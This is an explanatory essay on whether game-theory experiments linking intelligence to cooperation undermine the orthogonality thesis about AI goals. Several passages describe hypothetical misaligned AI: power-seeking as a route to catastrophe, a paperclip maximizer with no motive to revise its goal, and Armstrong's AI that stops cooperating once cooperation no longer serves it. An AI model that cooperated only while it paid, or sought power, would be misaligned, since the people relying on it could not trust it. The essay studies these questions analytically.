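# What dilemma-game evidence on intelligence and cooperation implies for the orthogonality thesis

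## The orthogonality thesis and the games that measure cooperation

The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). People who worry about very capable AI use it to explain how a machine could plan brilliantly and still pursue a pointless or terrible goal. Economists have measured how cooperation varies with intelligence in simple games, and some readers take their findings as evidence against the thesis.

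Suppose an economist gives a few hundred students a Raven test, which measures non-verbal reasoning by having them complete patterns. She puts the high scorers in one room and the low scorers in another, and both groups play the same game for money. Each player gains a little by betraying a partner, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. By the end of the session, the high scorers cooperate far more than the low scorers. Someone who hears about this might conclude that smarter agents are nicer, and that a machine much smarter than any person should be nicer still.

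But cooperation earned money in that game, so even a student who cared about nobody else in the room had a reason to cooperate, provided she could see that reason. To judge what the result implies for the thesis, it helps to know exactly what the thesis claims and what the game rewards.

### What Bostrom means by intelligence

Bostrom begins by arguing that human minds differ little from one another compared with the full range of possible minds. This is true even of Hannah Arendt, a political philosopher, and Benny Hill, a television comedian, who seem so different only because people are used to comparing humans with humans. An alien would at least have evolved, so it might care about food, injury and offspring, and if it came from a social species, it might also resent free-riders or care about its reputation. An artificial mind need not care about any of these things. Its one basic goal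 could be to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines.

He then pictures intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph, with a possible agent at each point. The argument depends heavily on his narrow definition of intelligence as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Means-ends reasoning is working out which actions will bring about a given result. It doesn't include asking whether the result is worth having. If an agent's goal is to count sand, for example, improving at this kind of reasoning makes it better at counting sand.

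Bostrom deliberately uses a narrow sense of intelligence. He borrows an example from the moral philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way except when it falls on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit thought him irrational. That may be right, but the man could still be a superb planner, which would make him intelligent in Bostrom's sense. Bostrom makes the same argument about morality. Even if there are objective moral facts, and anyone who fully grasped them would have to act on them, an agent could plan superbly without the faculty needed to grasp them.

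This holds partly by definition. But planning skill is what makes an agent effective, so it is the right ability to ask about if the worry is what a powerful system would do.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think the definition causes a problem in the standard argument for existential risk. They reconstruct that argument from two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goals. In the first premise, they say, "intelligence" means general intelligence, the human kind and more of it. Humans reflect on their goals and sometimes revise them, so a general superintelligence should be able to do so too. In the second premise, "intelligence" means only the instrumental kind. They accept each premise on its own reading but deny that together they make a valid argument.

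Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* gives a good reply to this, which is that a system can be able to revise a goal without having a motive to revise it. A system whose only final goal is to make paperclips could reconsider that goal, and could perhaps write excellent ethics papers about it, but it would have no motive to change the goal because doing so would mean fewer paperclips. Dung also concedes that intelligence and final goals could be independent in AI systems yet linked in humans, which matters a good deal for evidence from student volunteers.

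### Possible is not the same as likely

Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013) is the longest early defence of the thesis, and he opens it by admitting that the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants above all to be less efficient will not stay intelligent for long, and one whose goal takes five planets' worth of material to write down cannot function at all. He therefore defends a narrower claim, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal is feasibly simple and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence.

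His main argument spells out what somebody who denies this has to believe. If a goal G cannot go with high intelligence, then no efficient algorithm with goal G can exist, and no training regime or evolutionary pressure could ever produce one. A human society with huge resources, a strong motive and a million years would fail to build one. The society could not achieve G even if it badly wanted to. That last commitment looks absurd for almost any G.

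Armstrong also imagines an "Oracle", a system that does nothing except answer questions accurately. If an agent of ordinary ability with goal G asks the Oracle which action would serve G best, the pair amounts to a superintelligence with goal G. So anyone who denies the thesis has to say that nobody could build an Oracle. Armstrong also repeats an online commenter's question about how good a chess computer would have to get before it started feeding the hungry.

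These arguments seem strong. They are arguments about what can exist, though, and the thesis has a second and more ambitious use. It is worth having separate names:

- The possibility version is the thesis read as saying only that such combinations of intelligence and goals can exist.
- The tendency version is the stronger claim that greater intelligence does not by itself make good goals likely.

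One can consistently accept the possibility version of the thesis and reject the tendency version, because an outcome can be possible but very unlikely, like a fair coin landing heads a hundred times in a row.

In *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Cooper (2022) complains that people move from claims about what is theoretically possible to claims about what is likely, though arguments for the first have virtually no bearing on the second. Cooper adds that the name makes the confusion worse because many readers take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". In an informal poll on what the thesis implies, 14 of 16 respondents chose the option that intelligence and goals have no relationship, or only an extremely weak one. In a reworded poll, 10 of 13 picked options about possibility. Cooper admits that the samples are tiny and that the wording clearly mattered,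 but people who use the term do seem to disagree about what it means.

Complete independence, where knowing how intelligent an agent is would reveal nothing about its goals, is a stronger claim than the tendency version. Under the tendency version, intelligence and kindness could still correlate somewhat among humans because of upbringing or income, without intelligence making people kind.

Anyone who wants to conclude that the risk from AI is serious in practice needs the tendency version of the thesis. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) places the thesis inside the longer argument for that risk. If power helps with almost any final goal, capable agents will tend to seek it, and the danger comes from what they then do with it. The thesis supplies the premise that high capability does not guarantee any particular final goal, such as human welfare or an aversion to power.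 That premise is only a claim about what is possible, which is too weak to show that the risk is serious. Dung points out that the thesis as Bostrom states it is compatible with a superintelligence being very likely to have good goals, and that if this were so, it would undermine the arguments for existential risk.

The case for catastrophe could fail even if the tendency version of the orthogonality thesis is true, because it also depends on the claim that agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines this claim and finds that no leading defence establishes it strongly enough to support the argument from power-seeking.

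The game experiments can provide evidence about the tendency version of the thesis but hardly any about the possibility version. However many kind geniuses there are, a single unkind one is enough to show that unkind geniuses are possible. Armstrong gives several examples, including Isaac Newton, who was vindictive, and Ted Kaczynski, who was a murderer.

Critics of the thesis today mostly target the tendency version, whether or not they put it that way. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because it assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. On this account, perception, learning and reasoning evolved to serve survival, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs. That may well be true, but it does not show that intelligence leads to kindness, since a creature's needs can be thoroughly selfish and still guide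 what it learns.

*The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* opens by quoting a more direct objection from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. He says that anyone who accepts the practical version of the thesis can't regard education and knowledge as ways to make people morally better. This doesn't seem to follow. A man who wishes his neighbours well but gives them bad medical advice will treat them better if he learns some medicine, even though his final goals stay the same.

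### Wanting something and using it

The medical case, like the rest of the dispute, depends on the distinction between final and instrumental goals. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it serves another goal. In Armstrong's example, someone holds a gun to a clerk's head and orders him to fill in forms. The clerk's final goal is not to get shot. Filling in the forms is an instrumental goal, which he may pursue with great care. Once the gun is gone, he stops, even though he is just as intelligent as before.

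One player in a dilemma game may cooperate because she wants her partner to do well, and another because cooperating makes her the most money. As long as cooperation remains the most profitable choice, their behavior may not reveal their motives. Armstrong argues that the ability to cooperate with agents of similar ability would generally be useful to an agent whatever its final goals. He adds in a footnote that an AI skilled in cooperation would stop cooperating once doing so no longer served its purpose.

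### The prisoner's dilemma

In a dilemma game, each player gains by defecting (betraying the others), but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. The prisoner's dilemma is the two-player case, in which each player chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Game theorists label the payoffs T for a lone defector, R for each player when both cooperate, P for each when both defect, and S for a lone cooperator. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016) used T = 50, R = 48, P = 25 and S = 12 in an experiment with university students, described in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*.

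| Own payoff, then partner's | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 48, 48 | 12, 50 |
| Defect | 50, 12 | 25, 25 |

In a one-shot game, the two players play only once, so neither can reward or punish the other later. If the partner cooperates, a player gets 50 by defecting and 48 by cooperating. If the partner defects, the player gets 25 by defecting and 12 by cooperating. A player therefore does better by defecting, whatever the partner does. But if both players follow this reasoning, they get 25 each instead of the 48 each they would have gotten by cooperating.

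In a repeated game, the same two people play over many rounds, so betraying the other player in one round can lower a player's own payoff in later ones. Experimenters usually leave the number of rounds to chance. After each round, the same pair plays another with a fixed probability, called the continuation probability (δ). With δ = 0.75, a match lasts four rounds on average. Leaving the length open matters because players in a known last round could betray each other without affecting any later play.

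Now suppose both players adopt the harshest possible rule: cooperate until the other defects, then defect for the rest of the match. Does it pay to break the rule? The second round happens with probability δ, the third with probability δ², and so on. A player who keeps cooperating can therefore expect

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

A player who defects now collects T once. From then on the partner defects every round, the best answer to that is to defect as well, and the total comes to

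T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ).

Cooperation holds when the first total is at least as large as the second:

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiply both sides by (1 − δ) to get R ≥ T − δT + δP, and rearrange:

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With these payoffs, that is (50 − 48)/(50 − 25) = 2/25, or 0.08. The expected future of the match is the same in every round, so a player who has no reason to defect now will have none later. The threat is also believable, because once both players expect defection, defecting is each one's best reply.

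The threshold is so low because betrayal gains 2 points today but loses 23 points, the gap between 48 and 25, in every later round. An 8 per cent chance of meeting again is enough to make the expected loss equal the gain. At δ = 0.75, steady cooperation is worth 192 points and betrayal 125.

When δ is above 0.08, cooperation can last between two players who both expect it, but sensible people won't necessarily cooperate. Constant defection by both is also stable at any δ, because neither gains by being the only one to cooperate. A player who opens with cooperation therefore takes a risk. If her partner always defects, she gets 12 in the first round instead of 25, and ends up 13 points worse off than if she had always defected. If her partner follows the same rule as she does, then at δ = 0.75 she ends up 67 points better off than if she had always defected. Cooperating is therefore the better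 bet if she puts the chance of a cooperative partner above 13/80, about 16 per cent. At δ = 0.5 her possible gain shrinks to 21 points, and she needs a chance above 13/34, about 38 per cent. At δ = 0.08 she has nothing to gain and would need to be certain of her partner.

### Two readings of the same behaviour

To play this game well, a player has to notice that 2 points now are worth less than 23 points in each later round, guess what kind of partner she has, and stick to her plan when she could make a quick gain. All of that is means-ends reasoning, so if high scorers cooperate more, there is an obvious explanation. On this means reading, abler players want money about as much as everyone else does, but they cooperate more because they are quicker to see how to earn it.

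On the values reading, greater ability shifts an agent's final goals towards concern for others. Cooper suggests that an agent might be unable to model social behaviour well without acquiring some genuine sense of social responsibility, but takes no view on how likely this is. If something like that holds for people, the high scorers have come to care more about how their partners do.

If the means reading is right, the experiments are consistent with Bostrom's view, since he expects a more intelligent agent to be more likely to recognise the true instrumental reasons for its actions. If the values reading is right, they are evidence against the tendency version of the thesis, at least for humans. Both readings could be partly right.

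To make the values reading exact, let w be the value a player puts on a point for her partner relative to a point for herself. A selfish player has w = 0, and someone who counts her partner equally has w = 1. If she expects her partner to cooperate in the one-shot game, cooperating is worth 48 + 48w to her and defecting 50 + 12w, so she cooperates once w reaches 2/36, or about 0.06. Very little concern is enough, because defecting gains her 2 points and loses her partner 36. If she expects her partner to defect, cooperating is worth 12 + 50w and defecting 25 + 25w, so w has to reach 0.52. A defection in a one-shot game can therefore come from distrust as easily as from selfishness, so inferring anyone's values from it takes some care.

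In a repeated game at δ = 0.75 between partners who trust each other, w, the weight a player puts on her partner's payoff, has little effect on whether she cooperates. A selfish player (w = 0) cooperates because she earns 192 points by cooperating and 125 by defecting, and a player with w = 0.06 cooperates too. If the match lasts only one round and the partners still trust each other, the selfish player defects, while the player with w = 0.06 still cooperates.

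## The case that the findings count against the thesis

People who favour the values reading accept that cooperation was advantageous in the two-room experiment, but they think good reasoning also changes what people want. They first cite a comparison of American universities.

### Test scores and cooperation across universities

In 2008, the economist Garett Jones pooled 36 repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments run at American colleges and universities between 1959 and 2003, with thousands of participants. He compared the groups by their school's average score on the SAT, an admissions test whose results correlate strongly with IQ. Students cooperated 5 to 8 per cent more often for every additional 100 points in their school's average. If the relation is linear, students at a school averaging 1,300 would cooperate 15 to 24 per cent more often than students at a school averaging 1,000.

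The difference is large, but the study compares schools, which differ in more than their students' reasoning. Students at a selective university may be richer, for example, or more likely to run into one another after the experiment. In an online discussion of the study, *[LINK] Higher intelligence correlates with greater cooperation*, one commenter suggests that a cooperative learning environment could raise both test scores and cooperation, and that the study's only check on environment, factoring out private schools, was a poor one. Another suspects that SAT scores reflect conscientiousness as much as intelligence, though a former SAT tutor replies that even strong effort barely changed people's scores.

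Experiments that test each player individually avoid the problem with schools, but those that use only repeated games in which cooperation pays can't separate the two readings either. Better evidence for the values reading has to come from elsewhere.

### Are abler players nicer?

Some of it comes from a later book by the same economist. In an extract from that book, *Economist Says Higher-IQ People are Nicer and More Cooperative*, Jones starts from advice by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who ran a tournament in which computer programs played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other. The winner, "tit for tat", opens by cooperating and then copies whatever its partner did last. Jones reduces Axelrod's advice to three rules: be patient, be pleasant and be perceptive. He thinks people with higher IQs are better at all three.

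Patience and perceptiveness fit the means reading because they are useful whatever a player wants, but pleasantness may be part of what a player wants. Jones claims that "higher-IQ people are nicer than most other people", at least in settings like the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

His best evidence is an experiment by the economists Stephen Burks, Aldo Rustichini and their collaborators with about a thousand trainee truck drivers. The first player could send money to a second player, a stranger, and the experimenters increased whatever was sent. The second player then decided whether to send any back. They played only once, so a selfish second player would keep everything, and a first player who expected this would send nothing. Trainees with higher IQs sent more. As second players, they were also more likely to repay a partner who had trusted them, and more likely to give nothing to one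 who hadn't.

The second players' behaviour is better evidence for the values reading than anything in the 36 university experiments. A first player may be betting that his partner will pay him back, whereas a second player already has the money and gains nothing in the game by returning it. Some of the abler trainees therefore seem to have cared about something besides their own earnings. But they were also quicker to answer meanness with meanness, which looks more like a stronger attachment to fair exchange than greater concern for other people's welfare. It could also be a habit of repaying favours that serves them well outside the laboratory.

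Jones's other examples are weaker. In a German experiment, each member of a small group chose how much to put into a common pot. If the total passed a threshold, the pot doubled and the players split it equally. Otherwise, they lost their contributions. Higher-IQ players put in more, but selfish players could have reason to contribute too. If the threshold were 10 euros and three members of a group of four had put in 8 between them, a fourth who added 3 would get back 5.50, her share of the doubled pot of 22. She would end up 2.50 better off than if she had kept her money, so a selfish player who could do the sum would contribute. Jones concedes that "it's hard to tell what their motives were".

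Jones also cites a study at Brown University in which students contributed to a common pot over several rounds. Students with higher IQs gave more in the early rounds and were more likely to vote for penalties on people who gave little. Jones calls the early generosity the smart thing to do because it signals cooperativeness to the other players, so he is explaining it as a means to an end. He also expects more intelligent people to be better at working out when kindness is "a fool's errand", which suggests that they would stop being kind when it didn't benefit them.

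### Pinker's escalator of reason

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that violence has fallen over the centuries and that reason is one of the causes. He cites the university experiments and the study of truck drivers as evidence that better reasoners cooperate more, and suggests that a society may become more cooperative as it gets smarter. IQ scores did rise through the twentieth century, mostly on questions that call for abstract reasoning.

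Pinker relabels the prisoner's dilemma as the "Pacifist's Dilemma" to explain how reason could reduce violence. Two sides each choose between peace and aggression. Each gains 5 points if both choose peace and loses 50 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gains 10 and its victim loses 100. He admits the numbers are arbitrary, but they help distinguish two ways of making peace more attractive.

One way is to change the consequences. A state can punish aggressors with a penalty of, say, three times what they gain by attacking a peaceful neighbour. If peace is worth 5 points and victory 10, the gain is 5 and the penalty is 15, so victory is now worth −5. Even a ruthless side then prefers peace to attacking a peaceful neighbour, although nobody's final goals have changed.

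The other way is to change how much each side cares about the other. Let w again be the weight a player puts on the other's payoff. If she expects the other side to be peaceful, peace is worth 5 + 5w to her and attacking is worth 10 − 100w, so she prefers peace once w exceeds 5/105, or about 0.05. If she expects an attack, staying peaceful is worth −100 + 10w and fighting back is worth −50 − 50w, so she prefers peace only once w exceeds 50/60, or about 0.83.

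Pinker describes two forces that raise w. One is a growing circle of sympathy, as people learn to imagine how others feel. The other, which he calls the escalator of reason, is the purest form of the values reading. A person steps back from her own position and gives another person's interests the same weight as her own, so w = 1 and she prefers peace whatever the other side does.

Pinker argues that better reasoning should raise w because a moral system built on human flourishing can be justified to everyone. Any community of thinkers who value their own interests and negotiate by giving reasons could agree to it. If I ask you not to hurt me, I need a reason that you will accept, and "because I'm me" won't do. Any reason that works will probably also count against my hurting you.

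However, even if I need to argue impartially to persuade you, my goals may not be impartial. A good negotiator can appeal to fairness and care only about the deal. The argument also assumes that I need your agreement. Pinker includes this assumption by limiting his claim to a community of thinkers who negotiate, but that limit makes the conclusion much narrower than "intelligence improves goals".

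The historical evidence is also hard to interpret. Literacy, trade, courts and policing spread over the same centuries as abstract reasoning, and several of them make peace more advantageous without changing anyone's values. Pinker gives each some of the credit. He describes the direct evidence on reasoning as correlations "and even a causal relation or two".

Pinker's claims about machines are even harder to reconcile with the case against the thesis. *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (Pinker, 2015) defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal and adds that "the goals are extraneous to the intelligence itself", which is very close to Bostrom's view. Pinker concludes, optimistically, that a superintelligent machine would have no reason to want to take over the world. He repeats the point in *We're told to fear robots*, an extract in Popular Science from his 2018 book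 *Enlightenment Now*. He says there that human reasoning comes with goals such as dominating rivals because natural selection is competitive, and that an artificial mind could just as easily resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures who cheerfully cook themselves for people to eat.

The two positions are compatible. In the book on violence, reason works on creatures who already care about their own lives and have to live with one another. In the later essays, intelligence without those starting points doesn't lead to any particular goals. But if a machine need not inherit our urge to dominate, it also need not inherit our sympathy or sense of fairness. So on Pinker's account, the link between intelligence and cooperation in humans is weak evidence about minds with a different origin.

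In the same extract, he argues that a truly intelligent machine wouldn't flood a town to keep a reservoir at the right level, because working out what people mean by an instruction is part of intelligence. That seems right about understanding, but his own distinction between thinking and wanting implies that a machine could understand exactly what we meant and still not care.

### The argument in steps

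The case doesn't depend on Pinker agreeing with it. It can go like this:

1. If greater intelligence does not by itself make good goals likely, there should be no link between intelligence and good behaviour.
2. Humans are the general intelligences we know best.
3. More intelligent humans cooperate more.
4. So the tendency version fails in the case we know best, and anyone who thinks that the link stops at machines owes an explanation.

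The first step is too strong, because the tendency version allows for a link that comes from upbringing or income. Defenders of the thesis may have invited the mistake, as Cooper points out in *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*. Armstrong writes that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on an agent's final goals. Cooper thinks he meant that very few pairings of intelligence and goals are impossible, but the phrase is more naturally read to mean that high intelligence is about equally likely to go with any goals. Someone who reads it that way will expect no link among humans and count any link as a refutation.

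A more careful first step is that a link between intelligence and cooperation is more likely if intelligence improves goals than if it doesn't, so finding one is some evidence that it does. The strength of that evidence depends on how well the means reading predicts the same result. Suppose the chance of finding more cooperation among abler players in a repeated game were 95 per cent on the values reading and 90 per cent on the means reading. The finding would then multiply the odds in favour of the values reading by 95/90, or about 1.06, which is a very small change. The behaviour of the second players in the truck-driver experiment should count for more, because the means reading doesn't predict it nearly as well.

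People also cite crime in support of the third step. People with higher measured intelligence have fewer convictions, which would be relevant if it reflected greater concern for victims. But they may be better at avoiding arrest, and they usually have easier ways to earn money, so they have less reason to steal even if they don't care about victims.

The fourth step has the most force. People who press it want a positive reason to expect machines to differ from us, and showing that machines *could* differ doesn't provide one. This demand is fair because when a pattern holds in every case we have looked at, we normally expect it to hold in the next one until someone gives a reason to think otherwise.

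But how strongly the pattern counts against the thesis depends on why it holds. If abler people cooperate because it benefits them, we should expect a machine to cooperate only when that benefits the machine. If they cooperate because of emotions that humans evolved, or because of how their parents raised them, we need some reason to think that the machine has an equivalent. The psychologists Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, accept that our evolutionary history might have tied intelligence to morality to some degree in humans, but they see no such tie in artificial agents. The known candidates for what produces the link in humans may be missing in machines, which is enough reason to doubt that it will hold there, even without proof that it must break.

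Someone who rejects the thesis can try to give a reason to expect the link between intelligence and cooperation to hold in any intelligent mind. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* offers one. It argues that we would expect a machine that can reason generally to get evolution right, even though we can imagine a brilliant reasoner who is wrong only about evolution, and a few clever creationists come close. If there are moral facts, we should expect the machine to get those right too. Being able to imagine a superintelligence that only wants paperclips therefore tells us little about how likely one is.

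This is a good reply to anyone who relies on imagination alone, but it needs two further assumptions, that there are moral facts for a machine to discover and that discovering them would change what it wants. Some philosophers accept both. Myers and Everett cite Thomas Nagel and Russ Shafer-Landau among those who think that moral reasons motivate any rational agent who is aware of them. The games don't help to settle whether either assumption is true. A student can work out that mutual cooperation earns 48 points a round without learning anything about morality.

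### When a means becomes an end

A better mechanism, which doesn't need moral facts, is that someone may start to cooperate because it benefits them and later come to value cooperation for its own sake. John Stuart Mill describes this kind of change in chapter 4 of *Utilitarianism* (1861). He argues that people first want money for what it buys, but many come to want the money itself, sometimes more than they want to spend it. He thinks the same happens with power and fame, and that people can come to love virtue in this way too.

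This idea applies to a player who cooperates because she sees that betrayal would lose her 23 points in every later round. After hundreds of profitable matches, cooperating may feel right to her, and she may then do it even with a stranger she will never meet again. Intelligence matters because an abler player finds the profitable arrangement sooner and so gets more practice at it. The means reading would be true of her at first and the values reading later. This could also explain why the abler truck drivers repaid strangers.

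Pinker describes something similar in whole societies. Once a state has punished violence for long enough, people can make a habit of restraint and keep to it when no one is watching. Trade may have a comparable effect because a merchant must see the customer's side to close a deal. Pinker thinks this may lead merchants to real consideration of other people's interests, "if not necessarily to warmth". As far as he knew in 2011, nobody had tested whether people who have just made a profitable exchange treat each other less aggressively.

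Whether a means turns into an end depends on how a mind learns. People tend to grow fond of whatever has regularly brought them rewards. A machine that calculated each time which action best served a fixed goal need not change in this way. It could cooperate many times and stop as soon as cooperation was no longer likely to serve that goal, much as Armstrong's clerk stops filling in forms once the gun is gone. A machine that learns from rewards might be more like us, because training strengthens whatever behaviour earned the reward, and the machine could end up with aims that merely accompanied the reward.

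Even then, the process doesn't favour good ends. Mill's example is the love of money. If a player did well for years by cheating, she could come to enjoy cheating in the same way, and an able cheat would get more practice at it than a clumsy one. So the process gives us a reason to expect good values from long experience in places where cooperation is rewarded. Intelligence helps a mind learn which behaviour is rewarded there, but it doesn't determine which behaviour is rewarded.

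### What people assume about clever machines

Many people seem to find the step from intelligence to morality natural before they have heard any argument for it. Myers and Everett tested this in nine preregistered studies with 3,895 participants in all, four of them pilots. ("Preregistered" means that the researchers recorded their plans before collecting the data.)

In two of the pilots, participants read expert views that were either optimistic or pessimistic about how intelligent future AI would be. Those who read the optimistic version rated the AI as more moral, more trustworthy and more dangerous. The researchers had illustrated the AI's intelligence with a breakthrough in vaccine research, which may have made the AI look good for reasons other than intelligence, so they described intelligence more generally in the remaining studies.

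In the other two pilots, each participant first rated an AI comparable to current systems and then read about a breakthrough that had rapidly increased either its intelligence or its morality. Participants who learned that the AI had become more intelligent also rated it as more moral. Across the nine studies, people inferred both moral competence and moral motivation from intelligence, expecting a smarter machine to be better at telling right from wrong and to care more about doing right.

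The second inference applies the values reading to machines. These studies can't show that it is wrong, but they give us a reason to be careful about how we react to the game experiments. If we already expect clever agents to be good, a finding that clever students cooperate will seem to confirm it, even when money explains the result just as well.

Myers and Everett allow that the inference may be roughly accurate for today's AI systems. Growing evidence suggests that more capable models agree better with human moral intuitions. They attribute this largely to developers' safety training efforts, and say that a capable model without such training does not show the same agreement. Someone who credits intelligence instead would have no reason to worry about a powerful model that a company had released without the training. However, when participants read that an AI had become more intelligent,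 they rated it as more dangerous as well as more moral.

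## The case that the findings leave the thesis standing

Someone who accepts the orthogonality thesis can agree that abler students cooperate more and still deny that this counts against it. There are three arguments for this position, which people often conflate. The first is that a correlation can't show that exceptions are impossible. This is enough to defend the possibility version of the thesis, but not the tendency version. The second argument, which gives the tendency version some support, is that humans are too alike for a trend among them to reveal much about other minds. The third supports it more strongly: abler people would cooperate more in these games even if ability only made them better at getting what they already wanted.

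### A correlation leaves room for exceptions

A correlation describes how two things vary together on average, so it rules out a combination of them only if it is perfect. Suppose, for illustration, that intelligence and kindness both follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.3, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. A person brighter than 99 per cent of others would have about a 23 per cent chance of being less kind than average. Even with a correlation of 0.8, which would be very strong for two human traits, the chance would be about 1 in 1,000.

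Critics can fairly reply that this makes the possibility version hard to refute only by making it a weak claim. It is still worth stating, because many people first respond to the worry about AI by saying that a clever enough machine would *have* to realise that killing people is wrong, and no correlation could establish that.

But the same arithmetic can also be reassuring. If the correlation of 0.3 held for a mind ten standard deviations above the human average in intelligence, the chance of that mind being less kind than the average person would be under 1 in 1,000. Someone who trusted that figure could accept that a brilliant and cruel machine is possible without worrying much about it. The figure is reliable only if the trend continues far beyond the people in whom anyone has measured it.

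### A narrow sample of minds

All the participants in these experiments had human brains, drives and childhoods, and their range of ability was narrow. In the experiment by Proto and colleagues, the high scorers averaged 20.1 correct answers on a Raven test of 30 pattern puzzles, and the low scorers averaged 14.4. A prediction about superintelligence would therefore have to extrapolate from a difference of about six correct answers between groups of university students.

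An analogy from online arguments about IQ and crime shows the risk of extrapolating a correlation far beyond the observed range. Large rockets such as the Saturn V tend to blow up less often than the small ones that start-ups build, but it would be foolish to build a rocket a hundred times bigger than the Saturn V and trust it to be safer still.

The rocket analogy doesn't explain why clever people would behave better. Big rockets are plausibly safer because an explosion costs more, so their builders spend more on testing, but nobody tests clever brains more thoroughly than other brains.

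Defenders of the thesis still need a reason to expect machines to differ from humans. One possible reason is that evolution gave humans similar basic wants. These vary much less than the many values people take, without examining them, from the group they grew up in. If more intelligent people are more careful in examining the beliefs they grew up with, they may drop more of them and end up closer to the basic wants, and so closer to one another. Intelligence would then change people's values in a predictable direction, but that direction would depend on the wants they already shared. A machine that started with different wants could examine its goals just as carefully and reach different values. This is speculative, but it shows how a real link between intelligence and values in humans could fail to carry over to machines.

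Some links between intelligence and goals are much less interesting. Nobody tries to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, a difficult result about whole numbers, without understanding what it states. Mathematical ambitions therefore go with mathematical ability, but this link has nothing to do with kindness. An abler person is also less likely to plan a utopia in which everyone works for free, because she can see it would probably fail, though she may want a better society just as much as the person who does plan it.

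The narrow-sample argument, however, weakens all the human evidence, including any that favours the thesis. If humans reveal little about other minds, then we can learn little about machines from vindictive geniuses or selfish students. The argument also leaves the human trend unexplained, so a defender of the thesis would do better to show that the trend is what we should expect if the thesis is true.

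### Sorting students by reasoning ability

The thesis alone doesn't predict anything about cooperation. It does if we add the means reading and assume that most students in a paid experiment want money. More intelligent students should then cooperate more wherever cooperation is the profitable choice but this is easy to miss.

The best test of this is an experiment by Proto and colleagues, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2019. On the first day, students at the University of Warwick took a Raven test of 30 patterns, with 30 seconds for each. They were paid £1 for every correct answer on three patterns chosen at random, to reduce the effect of differences in effort. The researchers never mentioned intelligence, and a day or two later they put those who had scored above the median in one session and the rest in another, without telling the students why. When they later asked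 roughly 100 participants how the sorting had worked, only one or two mentioned intelligence.

In the main treatment, 66 high scorers and 64 low scorers played the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs already described and δ = 0.75. After each match, everyone got a new anonymous partner from the same session. The two groups did not differ significantly in age, sex, attitude to risk or personality. They also attended the same university, which avoids the objection to Jones's comparison that selective universities differ from others in many ways.

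The two groups cooperated at about the same rate for roughly the first 20 rounds, but by the end the high scorers were cooperating in 80 to 90 per cent of rounds and the low scorers in about 40 per cent. An earlier version of the study, *Higher Intelligence Groups Have Higher Cooperation Rates in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2015), also examined the opening rounds of matches, when partners have no history together. Averaged over the whole session, high scorers cooperated in nearly 80 per cent of these opening rounds and low scorers in just over 50 per cent.

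The researchers also estimated the players' strategies by assuming that each player followed one of six simple strategies, with occasional slips, and calculating which mixture made the actual choices most likely. In the first five matches, about 34 per cent of each group always defected. In the last five, the figure had fallen to 4 per cent among high scorers, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Among low scorers it had risen to 51 per cent in the 2015 version and 44 per cent in the December 2017 version. These estimates are imprecise, with a standard error of about 10 points for the low scorers in the 2015 version, but the difference between the groups is large in both versions.

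The 2017 version also gives the average points per round that each strategy would have earned against the mixture of players in the same group:

| Strategy in the last five matches | High scorers: share using it | High scorers: points per round | Low scorers: share using it | Low scorers: points per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, but punish defection | 87% | 46.9 | 53% | 36.4 |
| Always cooperate | 9% | 46.5 | 3% | 32.0 |
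| Always defect | 4% | 32.7 | 44% | 29.0 |

High scorers decided faster and so got more practice, playing an average of 116 rounds compared with 80 for low scorers. But practice doesn't explain the whole difference. When Proto and colleagues compared the groups after a similar number of rounds, 21 per cent of high scorers always defected, compared with 43 per cent of low scorers.

### Defection lost the low scorers money

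Always defecting was a mistake even for a selfish player in the low-scoring group. To see why, take a player who cooperates until her partner defects. At δ = 0.75, the opening round makes up a quarter of an average match. Against a partner who always defects, she gets 12 in that round and 25 afterwards, which averages 0.25 × 12 + 0.75 × 25 = 21.75 points per round. Against anyone else, she gets 48. Since 44 per cent of the low scorers always defected, she could expect about

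0.44 × 21.75 + 0.56 × 48 ≈ 36.4 points per round.

Always defecting earned 29.0 points a round, more than 7 fewer than a selfish player could have earned. Cooperating would earn her more if the chance of a cooperative partner was above 16 per cent, and the real chance was over 50 per cent.

Neither group could see this table. Each player saw only her own matches, and someone who had met three defectors in a row might reasonably have expected a fourth. About as many high scorers as low scorers always defected at the start, but the high scorers learned which choices earned more and the low scorers mostly didn't.

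Much of the difference seems to have come from lapses. Proto and colleagues found that low scorers defected more often just after a round in which both players had cooperated. Defecting at that point gains 2 points but loses 67 in total if the partner punishes it for the rest of the match. The researchers compare this to "goal neglect", which the psychologist John Duncan and his colleagues had studied with a task in which people saw pairs of letters and numbers. They had to read out the letters on the right until a minus sign signalled a switch to the left. People with lower test scores missed the switch more often, even though they could state the rule when asked.

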